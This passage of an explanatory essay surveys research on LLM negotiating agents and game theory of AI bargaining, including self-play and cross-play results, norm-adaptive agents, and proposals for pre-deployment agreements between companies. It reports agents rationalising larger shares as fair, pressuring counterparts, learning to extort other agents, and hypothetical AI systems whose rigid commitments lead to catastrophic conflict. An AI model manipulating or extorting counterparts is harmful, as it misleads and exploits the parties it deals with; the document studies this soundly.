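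Extra information sometimes made agreement harder. When only the human drivers' agent was told to be fair, the agents reached agreement 70% of the time without the traffic information and 55% of the time with it. The human drivers' agent used the information to argue that human drivers deserve more road because they react more slowly and need larger safety gaps. This suggests that a language model told to be fair can still find reasons to consider a larger share for its own side fair, much as the students in the lawsuit experiments read shared evidence in their own favour.

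In a companion paper, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) examined the conversations from all 1,080 trials, 750 of which ended in agreement. At least once in every failed negotiation, one agent pressured or dismissed the other, which responded by raising its claim. This happened in only 2.7% of successful negotiations. Agents could recover from a hostile message if the recipient lowered its claim, even if its reply was also hostile.

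Aggressive instructions had much less effect in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because their asking prices were higher. After controlling for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect on sale prices or on the chance of a sale. The results may differ from those of the road-sharing game because a Claude agent could look for another buyer among dozens of colleagues' agents, while the road-sharing agents had one partner and five rounds.

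A negotiation can also continue after an offer is rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar totals, but the models made more cautious offers.

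### Losses from weak bargaining

Some of these losses would occur even if one company had built both agents. When copies of the same model bargain badly with each other, differences in training cannot explain it. The copies may still take different views because one is told to buy and the other to sell, but most of the waste in such tests seems to come from a lack of skill.

In Liang and Xu's self-play tests, the agents fell 4.6 percentage points short of the largest possible profit. Failed negotiations accounted for 1.1 points, and contracts that lost money for one side accounted for 0.6. The remaining 2.9 points came from profitable deals with the wrong quantity.

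The loss-making contracts came mostly from two older models that do not work through a problem before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted or obtained such a contract in 36% of its deals, usually because the buyer overestimated its revenue. The three flagship models never did in self-play. The MIT competition ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, so some of the competition's failures may reflect that model's limits. In one of the competition's chair negotiations, a buyer's agent paid $126 for the chair and a small cushion after pointing out that a shop sold a similar chair for $120.

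Stronger models can understand the other side's priorities and still bargain poorly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The payoffs below are for completed deals only, on a scale from 0 (no deal) to 1 (an agent's ideal contract).

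| Who knew the other side's priorities | No deal | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Buyer only | 12% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Seller only | 22% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Both | 14% | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Sellers did worse when they knew more about the buyer. In their written reasoning, they identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but they tended to grant them without asking for enough in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

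Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making agents state a trading plan before each offer, covering what they would concede and what they wanted in exchange. The resulting contracts were no more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, failures rose from 13% to 20%. That increase may be partly chance, because the researchers ran two sets of 100 negotiations with no shared information and no trading plan, and the failure rate was 13% in one set and 5% in the other.

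All these failures were avoidable, because there was always a contract that both agents should have preferred to no deal. Their permitted ranges overlapped on every term, and the researchers set the value of no deal equal to that of the worst contract an agent could sign.

### Losses from private information

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information can make some losses unavoidable when the buyer may value an item at less than it costs the seller. The wholesale negotiation is easier because both sides know that some order will be profitable and disagree only about its size and price. To find out how much loss the buyer's private information should cause in that negotiation, Liang and Xu calculated an equilibrium in which each side draws the correct conclusions from the other's offers.

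If the buyer opens, the quantity it requests reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts the first offer, while a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. These agents would agree after 1.25 rounds on average and earn almost all of the possible profit. Even if each round of delay reduced the value at the rates the agents were told, they would earn 96.4%.

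The language models took about three rounds and realised only 66.2% on the same measure, which penalises delay. Private information therefore explains about 4 points of the shortfall, and the models' way of bargaining explains the other 30. For instance, when a seller made the first offer, it typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between high and low demand, which suited neither kind of buyer. Liang and Xu treat the penalty for delay as a stress test, because a round between two language models takes only seconds. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve each offer.

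In the car negotiations, contracts were on average about 37% closer to the Pareto frontier when both agents knew each other's priorities than when neither did. The agents received only a ranked list of these priorities, so full information might have helped more. Still, most of the original gap to the frontier remained after the researchers removed much of the secrecy.

### Losses from hard-line instructions

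The MIT competition shows how an owner's instructions can prevent a deal that the model could have made. One seller's agent had instructions to open with extreme demands and never settle. It refused to sell the chair for less than $140, although the shop would pay it only $40. The buyer said it would buy the shop's chair for $120 instead, and the negotiation ended.

An aggressive agent may still make sense for its owner. Walsh reports that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms when they reached a deal. But if both owners use one, most talks may fail, as they did between the two aggressive road-sharing agents.

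### Losses from incompatible norms

Stubbornness and incompatible norms can both cause deadlock, but they should produce different patterns. If incompatible norms are the cause, two agents with different norms should do worse together than either does with a partner that shares its norm. Stastny and colleagues found this in one mismatched pairing of their coin-collecting agents. But in the road-sharing results, pairs with one fair and one aggressive agent agreed more often than two aggressive agents and less often than two fair ones. The number of aggressive agents seems to have mattered more than whether their instructions matched.

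Testing directly for miscoordination requires running the same agents in both self-play and cross-play. Liang and Xu did this with the flagship models of three companies. All 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies ended in a deal. For each of these pairs, the table compares the share of the possible profit that the pair realised with the average share its two models realised in self-play.

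| Pair | Average in self-play | Together | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro | 99.0% | 98.7% | 0.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 99.3% | 96.5% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 98.5% | 95.1% | 3.4 |

Almost all of the extra loss occurred when Qwen3-Max was the seller. It realised 91.9% of the possible profit with a GPT-5.2 buyer and 94.0% with a Gemini-3-Pro buyer, while the other models realised more than 98% when selling to Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu attribute the loss to Qwen's weakness as a seller. But Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% when it sold to a copy of itself, so the weakness appeared only with buyers from another company. It is unclear from the averages whether the two models' bargaining habits were incompatible or Qwen buyers had been making up for a fault in Qwen sellers.

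A more revealing test is to pair models that usually divide the surplus differently. When two copies of GPT-5.2 negotiated, the seller took about 62% of the surplus. When two copies of Qwen3-Max did, the buyer took about 91%. When a GPT-5.2 seller negotiated with a Qwen3-Max buyer, all 240 negotiations ended in a deal, and the buyer received about 59%. If both had insisted on their usual shares, which add up to more than 150% of the surplus, every negotiation would have failed.

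These models therefore had different habits but were not bound to them. Nobody had trained them to enforce a particular rule of fairness, as Stastny and colleagues had trained their agents to do, and their instructions were to refuse only deals that would lose money. The deadlock over the machine part came from firm limits, so two companies that rent such models and leave them free to concede would probably avoid it.

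The benchmark *PieArena*, which adapts exercises from business-school negotiation courses, also tests models against copies of themselves, against one another and against people, and ranks them by the results. Its design could show whether the small cross-play losses in the wholesale game grow when a contract involves more terms and less shared information.

Most of the other studies don't compare bargaining between copies of the same agent with bargaining between separately built agents. AgenticPay and the car negotiations used self-play, so their results may understate what separately built agents would lose. Project Deal mixed two models, but both came from Anthropic, which did not measure the surplus. The MIT competition came closest to testing separately built agents, since hundreds of people wrote instructions independently. But no agent faced a copy of itself, so we can't compare the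 competition's failure rates of 25% to 37% with how often the same agents would have failed to reach a deal with a partner given identical instructions.

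## Can one company protect itself by building a more flexible agent?

The flagship models in the wholesale tests reached deals with strangers because they were willing to give up their usual share. A company could deliberately build that willingness into its agent without the other side's consent. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that agents should resist exploitation and also keep cooperation from collapsing when two sides have different notions of fairness. Meeting both aims is much harder than meeting one. An agent can easily avoid causing a deadlock by accepting any deal, or avoid exploitation by accepting only deals that meet its own standard of fairness.

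### Agents with more than one norm

In Stastny and colleagues' sense, a norm covers both how to behave and how to respond to a breach. A norm-adaptive policy has at least two norms available and uses the history of the encounter to pick which one to follow at each step. The agent must follow each norm after some possible history, so a company can't make its agent norm-adaptive by adding a norm that the agent will never use. In the repeated concert game, an agent that always goes to Bach has one norm, while an agent that starts with Bach but switches to Stravinsky after five missed meetings is norm-adaptive.

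Stastny and colleagues built agents of this kind by extending their tit-for-tat method. The developer supplies a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one, and the agent works as follows:

1. It picks a welfare function from the set, either at random or by preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. If the other side behaves differently, the agent checks whether it is merely following another welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from its own set and does not punish.
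3. If the other side is really defecting, the agent punishes it, as the original version did.

The random draw in the second step is useful because if both friends' agents switched concerts after each miss, they would swap places and keep missing each other. If each draws between the concerts with even odds, they have a one-in-two chance of meeting each time, so on average they miss once before they meet.

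In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no welfare function. Results in the asymmetric Coin Game were less clear. The table gives the average scores when at least one agent accepted both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse function.

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | Both | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | Both | 0.95 |
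| Both | Utilitarian only | 0.85 |
| Both | Inequity-averse only | 0.91 |
| Both | Both | 0.91 |

With fixed norms, a utilitarian first agent and an inequity-averse second agent scored 0.12. Making the first agent flexible raised the score to 0.91, while making only the second flexible raised it to 0.69. A lack of common ground did not always cause failure in this game, since the fixed agents scored 0.92 with the roles swapped.

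Stastny and colleagues state that neither side loses when an agent adds functions to its set and keeps the original one, but the scores don't fully support this. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 together, and the score fell to 0.69 when the second became flexible. This may be because the flexible agent sometimes started with the other function, and the pair lost coins before it switched.

These agents also knew each other's payoffs, and their developers had written out the acceptable functions and the switching procedure by hand. A negotiating agent may lack both advantages. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, perhaps by comparing the axioms behind each rule. Language models could plausibly do this, but two of them might also disagree about how to settle a disagreement. Stastny and colleagues call the rules for settling disagreements "higher-order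 norms", and separate companies could choose incompatible ones.

### Chicken between the companies

A flexible agent avoids deadlock by sometimes accepting the outcome the other side prefers, and an inflexible counterpart can exploit this. In the Coin Game, an agent that accepts both functions ends up following the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts only that one.

The asymmetric concert game can illustrate the drawback. Suppose each friend's company can build either a flexible agent, which picks a concert at random after each miss, or an insistent one, which always goes to its own side's favourite. The game is long enough that a few early misses don't matter. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, so their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5.

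| | Stravinsky fan's agent is flexible | Stravinsky fan's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan's agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Bach fan's agent insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is flexible, each company does better with an agent that insists. The Bach fan gets 4 instead of 3, and the Stravinsky fan gets 2 instead of 1.5. If the other agent insists, each company does better with a flexible agent, because two agents that insist both get nothing. The companies are therefore playing Chicken before their agents meet, and building a flexible agent corresponds to swerving.

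Either company should build a flexible agent if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to insist. When the only choice was between two fixed concerts, giving way made sense only if the other side was more than two-thirds likely to insist. In the equilibrium where both companies choose at random, each insists a third of the time, so both insist one time in nine. In the random equilibrium of the original game, the friends missed each other five times in nine, and each earned half as much. The option of building a flexible agent therefore helps both sides, although each must still choose between insisting and being flexible.

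A company can also build an agent that draws its own favourite more often. If the Bach fan's agent draws Bach 90% of the time and the other agent draws evenly, they still miss only once on average, but they settle on Bach 90% of the time. The Bach fan gets this advantage without any extra misses, so both companies have a reason to try it. If both agents draw their own favourite 90% of the time, they miss about four and a half times on average before they agree.

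An agent's flexibility can be exploited when the other side can see it. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni considers two AI bargainers, Alice and Bob, that can make credible conditional commitments. If Bob's program lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, Alice has an incentive to write a program that demands more from programs like his. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, but her program could demand more if he has looked. Bob might therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a conflict. DiGiovanni concludes that these ways of avoiding conflict can fail, not that conflict is inevitable.

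DiGiovanni also doubts that such bargainers will be in equilibrium, because each has a reason to commit before learning what the other will do. The one-third figure is therefore a threshold that a company can compare with its own estimate of how many companies will insist, rather than a prediction.

### A limit on agents that nobody can exploit

Stastny and colleagues argue that any algorithm faces this tradeoff between exploitability and robustness. Suppose the first company's norm has the two agents play policies A₁ and A₂, while the second company's norm has them play B₁ and B₂. Both pairs are equilibria. Each company builds its agent to follow its own norm, so A₁ plays against B₂.

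Because B₁ and B₂ form an equilibrium, the first company cannot do better against B₂ by replacing B₁ with A₁. The same reasoning applies to the second company against A₁. Therefore:

V₁(A₁, B₂) ≤ V₁(B₁, B₂)

V₂(A₁, B₂) ≤ V₂(A₁, A₂)

Each company gets at most what the other company's norm would have given it. If the Bach fan's company follows the Bach norm and the Stravinsky fan's company follows the Stravinsky norm, the limits are 2 for the Bach fan's company and 1 for the Stravinsky fan's. Over many evenings, the agents could reach these limits by meeting at Bach a third of the time, meeting at Stravinsky a third of the time, and failing to meet the rest of the time.

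The paper states a stricter limit, that each side gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two norms. This is correct if each company trains on the norm it prefers, but it doesn't follow in general. Suppose the Bach fan's company trains on the Stravinsky norm and the Stravinsky fan's company trains on the Bach norm. The stricter limit would still be 2 and 1, but the equilibrium conditions allow up to 4 and 2. Agents that averaged 2.5 and 1.5 together would exceed the stricter limit without violating either equilibrium condition.

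The tradeoff still holds after this correction when each company prefers its own norm, which is the most important case. The limits are then too low to allow any Pareto-optimal outcome, so a pair of agents that reaches one must include an agent that the other side could exploit. For example, if the Stravinsky fan's agent yields to an agent that insists on Bach, the Bach fan gets 4 instead of 2. The Bach fan's company therefore gains by insisting, so the Stravinsky norm is no longer an equilibrium.

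### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can yield some of the time, rather than always or never. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky suggests that a responder should accept every offer it considers fair and accept unfair ones with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and the responder considers 50 fair, but the proposer offers 40 and keeps 60. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer averages 60*p*, which is less than 50 if *p* is below 5/6. Yudkowsky's example formula, scaled up from a $10 game, sets the probability of accepting an offer of *q* at (50/(100 − *q*))^1.01. The exponent makes this slightly lower than the break-even probability.

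| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 16.8 |
| 30 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 28.8 |
| 10 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 44.8 |

The proposer's average hardly changes, so the responder bears nearly all the loss from a low offer. But a responder that refused everything below 50 would get nothing from a proposer whose honest estimate of a fair offer was 49, and accepting everything would attract low offers.

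Suppose that in the sale of the machine part, the seller's agent asks for 85 and the buyer's agent considers 75 fair. At 85 the seller gains 25 instead of 15, so the buyer's agent would accept just under 60% of the time. Together, the companies would average about 24 of the 40 surplus, whereas with firm limits they would get nothing.

The same rule could ease the game of Chicken between the companies. A flexible agent that recognises an insistent partner could give way for good with a probability just under three quarters, and otherwise never give way. Insisting would then earn the Bach fan just under 3 and the Stravinsky fan just under 1.5, slightly less than each would earn by being flexible, so neither company would gain by insisting, as long as it knew about the rule in time. If a flexible agent met an insistent partner anyway, it would earn less than if it always gave way. The Bach fan,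 for instance, would average 1.5 instead of 2.

Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal and also give the other side no incentive to lie about its preferences. In response, Yudkowsky proposed accepting some waste.

Yudkowsky's original version, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, did not rely on chance. Suppose the first agent thinks it fair for each to get 12, the second thinks it fair for the first to get 11 and itself 13, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. If the first agent accepted 11 for itself and 13 for the second, it would reward the second for holding a self-serving view. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second then gets less than the 12 it would get under the first agent's idea of fairness.

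In the comments, Armstrong proposed giving each side the share that the other side considers fair for it, which here means 11 and 12. Both sides prefer that to 10 and 11. It is also the highest pair of payoffs that Stastny and colleagues' argument would allow if each agent followed its own norm. Another commenter objected that under Armstrong's rule, an agent's idea of fairness affects only the other side's payoff, so a spiteful agent could lower that payoff without lowering its own. Under Yudkowsky's version, each unfair demand slightly lowers the payoff of the side that makes it.

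Human responders seem to punish low offers more harshly than Yudkowsky's formula would. In the figures he cites for a $10 game, they accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers, so proposers averaged $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15. Extra harshness can make sense when some responders are more lenient. If most would accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, but more than 1 in 14 would accept it 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart gains by offering $3 instead of $5.

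### When refusing does not deter

A refusal deters the other side only if it leaves that side worse off. Yudkowsky warns that punishing an unfair price by trading less does not work if the other side can get the same terms elsewhere. A seller's agent that can reopen the talks, or approach another copy of the buyer's agent, could keep asking for 85 until a buyer's agent accepts.

The buyer's agent also has to know how much the seller gains at each price. If it must rely on the seller's figures, the seller can overstate its cost and make 85 look fair. Yudkowsky's proposal also takes a fair division as given and covers only how to enforce it.

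*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) raises a more basic objection. The rule deters a proposer only if the proposer's policy takes the responder's policy into account. But the responder's developers fixed their policy without adapting it to the proposer's, to avoid exploitation. The proposer's developers may have reasoned the same way and committed to demanding 60 from everyone, hoping that most agents would accept. In that case, the refusals cost both sides money without changing the proposer's policy.

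This is a serious problem for companies that train their agents offline, though it should matter less over many sales. A seller that loses two in five sales at a price of 85 has a reason to lower it, if its developers can work out why the sales are failing.

DiGiovanni also points out that an agent may refuse to take part in a procedure like Yudkowsky's. If both sides know the procedure will prevent a damaging conflict, one may demand more than it otherwise would, and the other may stay out for that reason. The first side could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

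### Training with unfamiliar partners

These rules help only if an agent recognises that its partner is following a different norm. Research on zero-shot coordination has produced several ways to train agents to work with partners they have never met, mostly in games where both players receive the same reward.

One of the first such methods was other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, explain it with the card game Hanabi, where one pair of agents might use "blue" to mean "play this card" and another might use "red". Other-play shuffles interchangeable labels, such as colours, separately for each agent in every round of training. A convention that depends on a particular colour then fails, so the agents learn to do without it. Hayler and colleagues used a similar method to test language models, giving each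 player its own random numbering of ten identical levers so that players could not use the numbers as focal points.

Other-play removes arbitrary choices, but the choice between two norms in a bargaining problem may not be arbitrary. In the symmetric concert game, swapping both the friends and the concerts leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a version of other-play that can swap players would discourage an agent from always insisting on Bach. In the asymmetric game, no relabelling turns payoffs of 4 and 1 into 2 and 2, so the training would not rule out either norm.

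Muglich and colleagues extend other-play to relabellings that turn one of the best policies into another that earns as much, even if the relabelling alters the game itself. This covers more conventions, but it doesn't make the two concerts equivalent. One company also can't use other-play entirely alone, because in this line of research developers first agree on a learning rule and then apply it separately.

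A company can act alone by training its agent against many simulated partners. But Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the agent may learn one compromise policy that works tolerably with everyone instead of adapting to each partner. They used a 16-round game in which Alice uses a letter to signal a number from 1 to 4 and Bob guesses the number. Each Alice has her own code, and Bob sees the right answer after every round. As the number of training partners grew, a single Bob trained on all of them struggled to adapt.

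Ni and colleagues instead grouped partners that played well together, trained a specialist for each group, and had the agent infer which group a new partner resembled. This agent did better than the single policy in the signalling game and in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. Like a norm-adaptive agent, it has several complete policies and picks one based on its partner's behaviour.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the setting instead of the partner. Each agent trained only with a copy of itself, but in a huge range of computer-generated Overcooked kitchens. On five standard kitchens they had never seen, these agents worked better with new partners than agents trained in those kitchens did. On 100 other new kitchens, agents trained with two leading single-kitchen methods scored zero. Jha and colleagues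 suggest that agents trained in varied kitchens learn general habits, such as keeping out of the other player's way, while agents trained in one kitchen learn sequences of moves.

They also had 80 people play with the agents. Participants rated the agents trained across many kitchens as the most adaptable and least frustrating, but agents trained with a rival method in the test kitchen scored higher. The researchers note that an agent may score lower if it adapts to a person who is playing badly, so accommodating a partner can hurt results even when both want the same thing.

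### Training for the worst a partner might do

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train each agent against an adversary that imitates its partner but departs from the partner's behaviour in harmful ways. The adversary pays a penalty for straying too far. If *x* is the partner's actual policy, the agent values its own policy at the lowest figure the adversary can reach by choosing *p* in:

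average payoff against *p* + (1/τ) × KL(*p*, *x*)

KL measures how far *p* differs from *x*. A higher τ makes departures cheaper for the adversary, so the agent prepares for worse behaviour.

In Qu and colleagues' games, the players share a reward but each is penalised for its own effort, so each has an incentive to leave the work to the other. In a simplified Overcooked game, the standard training method always produced pairs in which one agent did most of the work. Two agents that had each learned to rely on their partner's work did badly when paired. The risk-averse agents shared the work and did about as well with new partners as with those they had trained with. When small language models debated maths problems in pairs, risk-averse training led both models in a pair to get the right answer more often in all six combinations tested, with relative gains of 3% to 19%.

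One of Qu and colleagues' examples has nearly the same structure as the companies' choice between flexible and insistent agents. Both players earn 1 if at least one of them works, but each player who works loses 0.4. Each would rather leave the work to the other, but would rather work alone than have nobody work. If the players are risk-averse enough, the equilibria in which one player works and the other doesn't disappear.

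The formula makes flexibility much more attractive to the concert companies. With τ at 1, the Bach fan's company would choose a flexible agent if it thought the chance of the other company insisting was above about 3.5%, instead of 33%. For the Stravinsky fan's company, the threshold would be about 12%. If both companies reasoned this way, both would probably build flexible agents and avoid deadlock. If only one did and the other found out, the other would insist. Risk aversion protects a company from ending up without a deal, but can make it more likely to get the worse of two deals.

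### Adaptable agents whose interests conflict

Adapting to a partner can lead to an equilibrium without determining which side it favours. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes repeated games of Bach or Stravinsky in which agents had to learn the payoffs as they played. Even with the best method, agents were following some equilibrium only 78.6% of the time by rounds 190 to 200.

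An adaptable agent also lets its partner influence its behaviour. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to steer another that was still learning. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where agents otherwise settled on defecting and earned 1 each, the pair cooperated and earned 5.88 and 2.86. The researchers had changed the steering agent's payoffs so that it did best when both cooperated. A partner with other interests could steer an adaptable agent towards a worse outcome.

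Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that a flexible agent can adapt to many opponents and still be exploited. They first trained an agent to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a wide variety of simple, fixed opponents. It learned to work out each opponent's strategy within a game and respond with whatever earned it most. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, in which it made cooperation the first agent's best response while taking an unfairly large share of the gains.

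When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Agents that trained from the start with a mixture of fixed opponents and other learners also ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that received information about each opponent at the start.

Variety in training can therefore produce cooperation between self-interested agents, but this result may not carry over to two companies' negotiators. The extortionate agents became cooperative by training against each other, which separate companies' agents do not do before release. A company that trains only against varied, fixed partners could release something like the first agent, and its counterpart could release something like the second. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has one obvious way to cooperate, whereas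 in a bargaining problem two agents could push each other to cooperate but still favour different deals.

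## What could companies agree on before they deploy?

A flexible agent can lower the risk of deadlock, but one company cannot decide alone which deal both agents will aim for. Two companies could agree on that before release. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, by Torges, makes the case for doing so. The essay is about AI systems powerful enough to transform society and bargaining failures far worse than a lost sale, but much of its argument also applies to ordinary trade.

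### From lost sales to catastrophe

Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how bad a coordination failure could be. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, so each was aligned with human values in at least that respect. They still came close to nuclear war, although both would probably have preferred even complete surrender. If AI systems with highly destructive weapons failed to agree on something important, the worst result could be human extinction.

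In the essay's simplest example, one system proposes a division of territory, the other accepts or refuses, and refusal leads to war. The second system may refuse because it is committed to its own standard of fairness. Its developers may have built in that commitment to deter exploitation, or the system may have learned it in training from other agents or human examples.

In a real dispute, the parties might fight on a limited scale and then resume talks. Torges replies that some weapons and commitments would leave no chance to negotiate again, and that private information would make failure more likely. The danger therefore depends on high stakes and rigid commitments, which the flagship models in the wholesale tests did not have.

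### Why bargaining skill may not be enough

Torges argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to agree. Skill helps an agent find good deals and understand the other side, but there may still be several good deals to choose from.

The agents could first discuss which rule to follow, but they would disagree about that in the same way. In the asymmetric concert game, the utilitarian rule selects Bach and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, so arguing for a rule amounts to arguing for a concert. A rule for choosing between rules would again favour one side. Training may also have fixed each agent's preferred rule before they meet.

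Torges considers the counterargument that capable agents will reason their way to a shared rule. They could compare the axioms behind each rule and settle on one that both find acceptable, even if it is neither agent's first choice. Torges replies that developers' training may not favour this kind of reasoning.

That reply is modest, but the argument about rules for choosing rules is also limited. It shows only that intelligence does not guarantee agreement, so intelligent agents might still agree most of the time. People often end such disputes without resolving them, by tossing a coin or splitting the difference. In the road-sharing experiment, two agents instructed to be fair almost always agreed. But they were copies of one model, and separately trained agents might have different ideas of a reasonable compromise.

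As a rough parallel, Torges cites a 2011 review by Matsumoto and Hwang, in which most studies found less cooperation between people from different cultures than between people from the same culture. Incompatible ideas of fairness could explain this, but distrust of strangers could too, so Torges treats the finding as weak evidence.

### Why developers may find agreement easier

Torges expects developers to agree more easily than their agents would, because developers don't yet know whom a rule will favour. Suppose two companies must choose a rule for the asymmetric concert game before they learn which friend each will represent, and each has an even chance of representing either. The utilitarian rule gives each company an average payoff of 2.5, the Nash rule 2.25 and the egalitarian rule 2. Both companies therefore prefer the utilitarian rule and can agree on it.

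They would still agree if one company had a 60% chance of representing the Bach fan. They would disagree again once that chance passed two thirds, because the other company would then do better under the egalitarian rule.

The argument therefore works better for some companies than for others. A manufacturer of machine parts knows its agent will sell them. A developer of general-purpose models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, has customers on both sides of many deals, so it has less reason to favour buyers or sellers.

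Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a slightly larger share, and that they often don't know exactly which deals are possible. Torges quotes Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who know all the best deals use tactics to secure their favourite, while negotiators without this knowledge have a reason to explore the options together. The second group may overlook better deals, but is less likely to end in stalemate.

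In the lawsuit experiments, students who read the testimony before learning their roles settled more often. Companies may likewise lose much of the advantage of not knowing their side if they wait to talk until they know their roles.

### Six possible agreements

Companies could agree on anything from a joint test to a single shared system. The table lists six options, roughly from least to most demanding.

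| Agreement | What each company must disclose | Does it enforce itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests and tournaments | Access to its agent | No |
| Common guidelines for negotiating | The text of the guidelines | Only the parts that neither side gains by breaking |
| A procedure for high-stakes negotiations | Its agent's view of both sides' payoffs | Only if agents sometimes refuse to use it |
| A method for estimating unknown facts | The method and the public data it uses | Largely, once both agents use it |
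| A welfare function with punishments | Its payoffs and much of its training method | Yes, if the agents are in equilibrium and the payoffs are true |
| A single joint system | Nearly everything relevant | No separate agent can deviate, but the partners need a way to govern it |

Torges argues that agreements to coordinate are generally self-enforcing. If both friends' agents have settled on Bach, an agent that switches to Stravinsky gets nothing. This holds for an agreement on a particular outcome, but not for a promise to build flexible agents, because each company would gain by secretly building an insistent one. Torges also mentions that a company may back out when it has to pay the costs of implementing the agreement, or when its leadership changes.

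#### Joint tests

Torges proposes "interlab" tournaments, in which different developers' systems interact during training or before release. The companies could use invented goods and prices, so that neither reveals its real price limits. Both would benefit if a test showed that their agents insist on incompatible prices, such as 85 and 75, before they lose a sale because of it.

After testing their agents together, the companies would still have to agree on which of them should change its agent. One company could also use the test to study the other's agent and train its own to exploit it. Academic tournaments show that such tests are practical, but a company that sells a negotiating agent has more to lose from exposing it than a student or researcher does.

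#### Common guidelines

Developers could give their agents the same written rules for bargaining, and give the same instructions to the people who rate agents' behaviour during training. The short statement of principles that made models stop relying on arbitrary signals was one such guideline.

Some guidelines benefit both sides and give neither a reason to cheat. If every agent treats an opening bid as negotiable, the misunderstanding over a buyer's opening bid of 65 can't arise. A ban on overstating costs is harder to maintain, because a seller can gain by breaking it. Companies that can't check what the other side tells them would benefit most from the ban.

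#### A procedure for high-stakes negotiations

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) describes a procedure for agents that understand their situation differently. Each agent reports its own model of the game, including the payoffs. If the two reports are close enough, the agents combine them into one model and apply an agreed rule to it. Otherwise, each agent does what it would have done without the procedure.

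In the machine part example, where the two companies measured the surplus differently, the seller's agent would report a cost of 70 and a value of 100, and the buyer's agent would report 60 and 90. The averages are 65 and 95, so splitting the surplus equally gives a price of 80.

The weakness is that each side gains by exaggerating. If the seller's agent reported a cost of 80, the price would rise to 82.5. Clifton's agents discourage this by refusing to combine reports that are too far apart. But honest reports can also be far apart, so the agents will sometimes reject a procedure that would have helped them.

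Clifton uses a game of Chicken to show how agents benefit from averaging their estimates of the payoffs. Each agent sees the payoffs with a random error and picks the equilibrium that appears to have the higher total payoff. Because their errors differ, both drive straight ahead a quarter of the time. When they average the payoffs they report, they work from the same figures and pick the same equilibrium.

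The procedure could also backfire. The agents might agree on a model in which conflict is the equilibrium, for example because neither side can credibly promise not to attack first. Training an agent to write down its goals and maximise them in negotiations could encourage it to do the same in other settings, which Clifton considers dangerous. The developers would also still need to coordinate on using the procedure.

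#### A shared way to estimate unknown facts

Companies can agree on a formula that scores how well an estimate fits the data both sides can see. Each agent then adopts the estimate with the best score, which helps the agents reach the same estimate without revealing private information.

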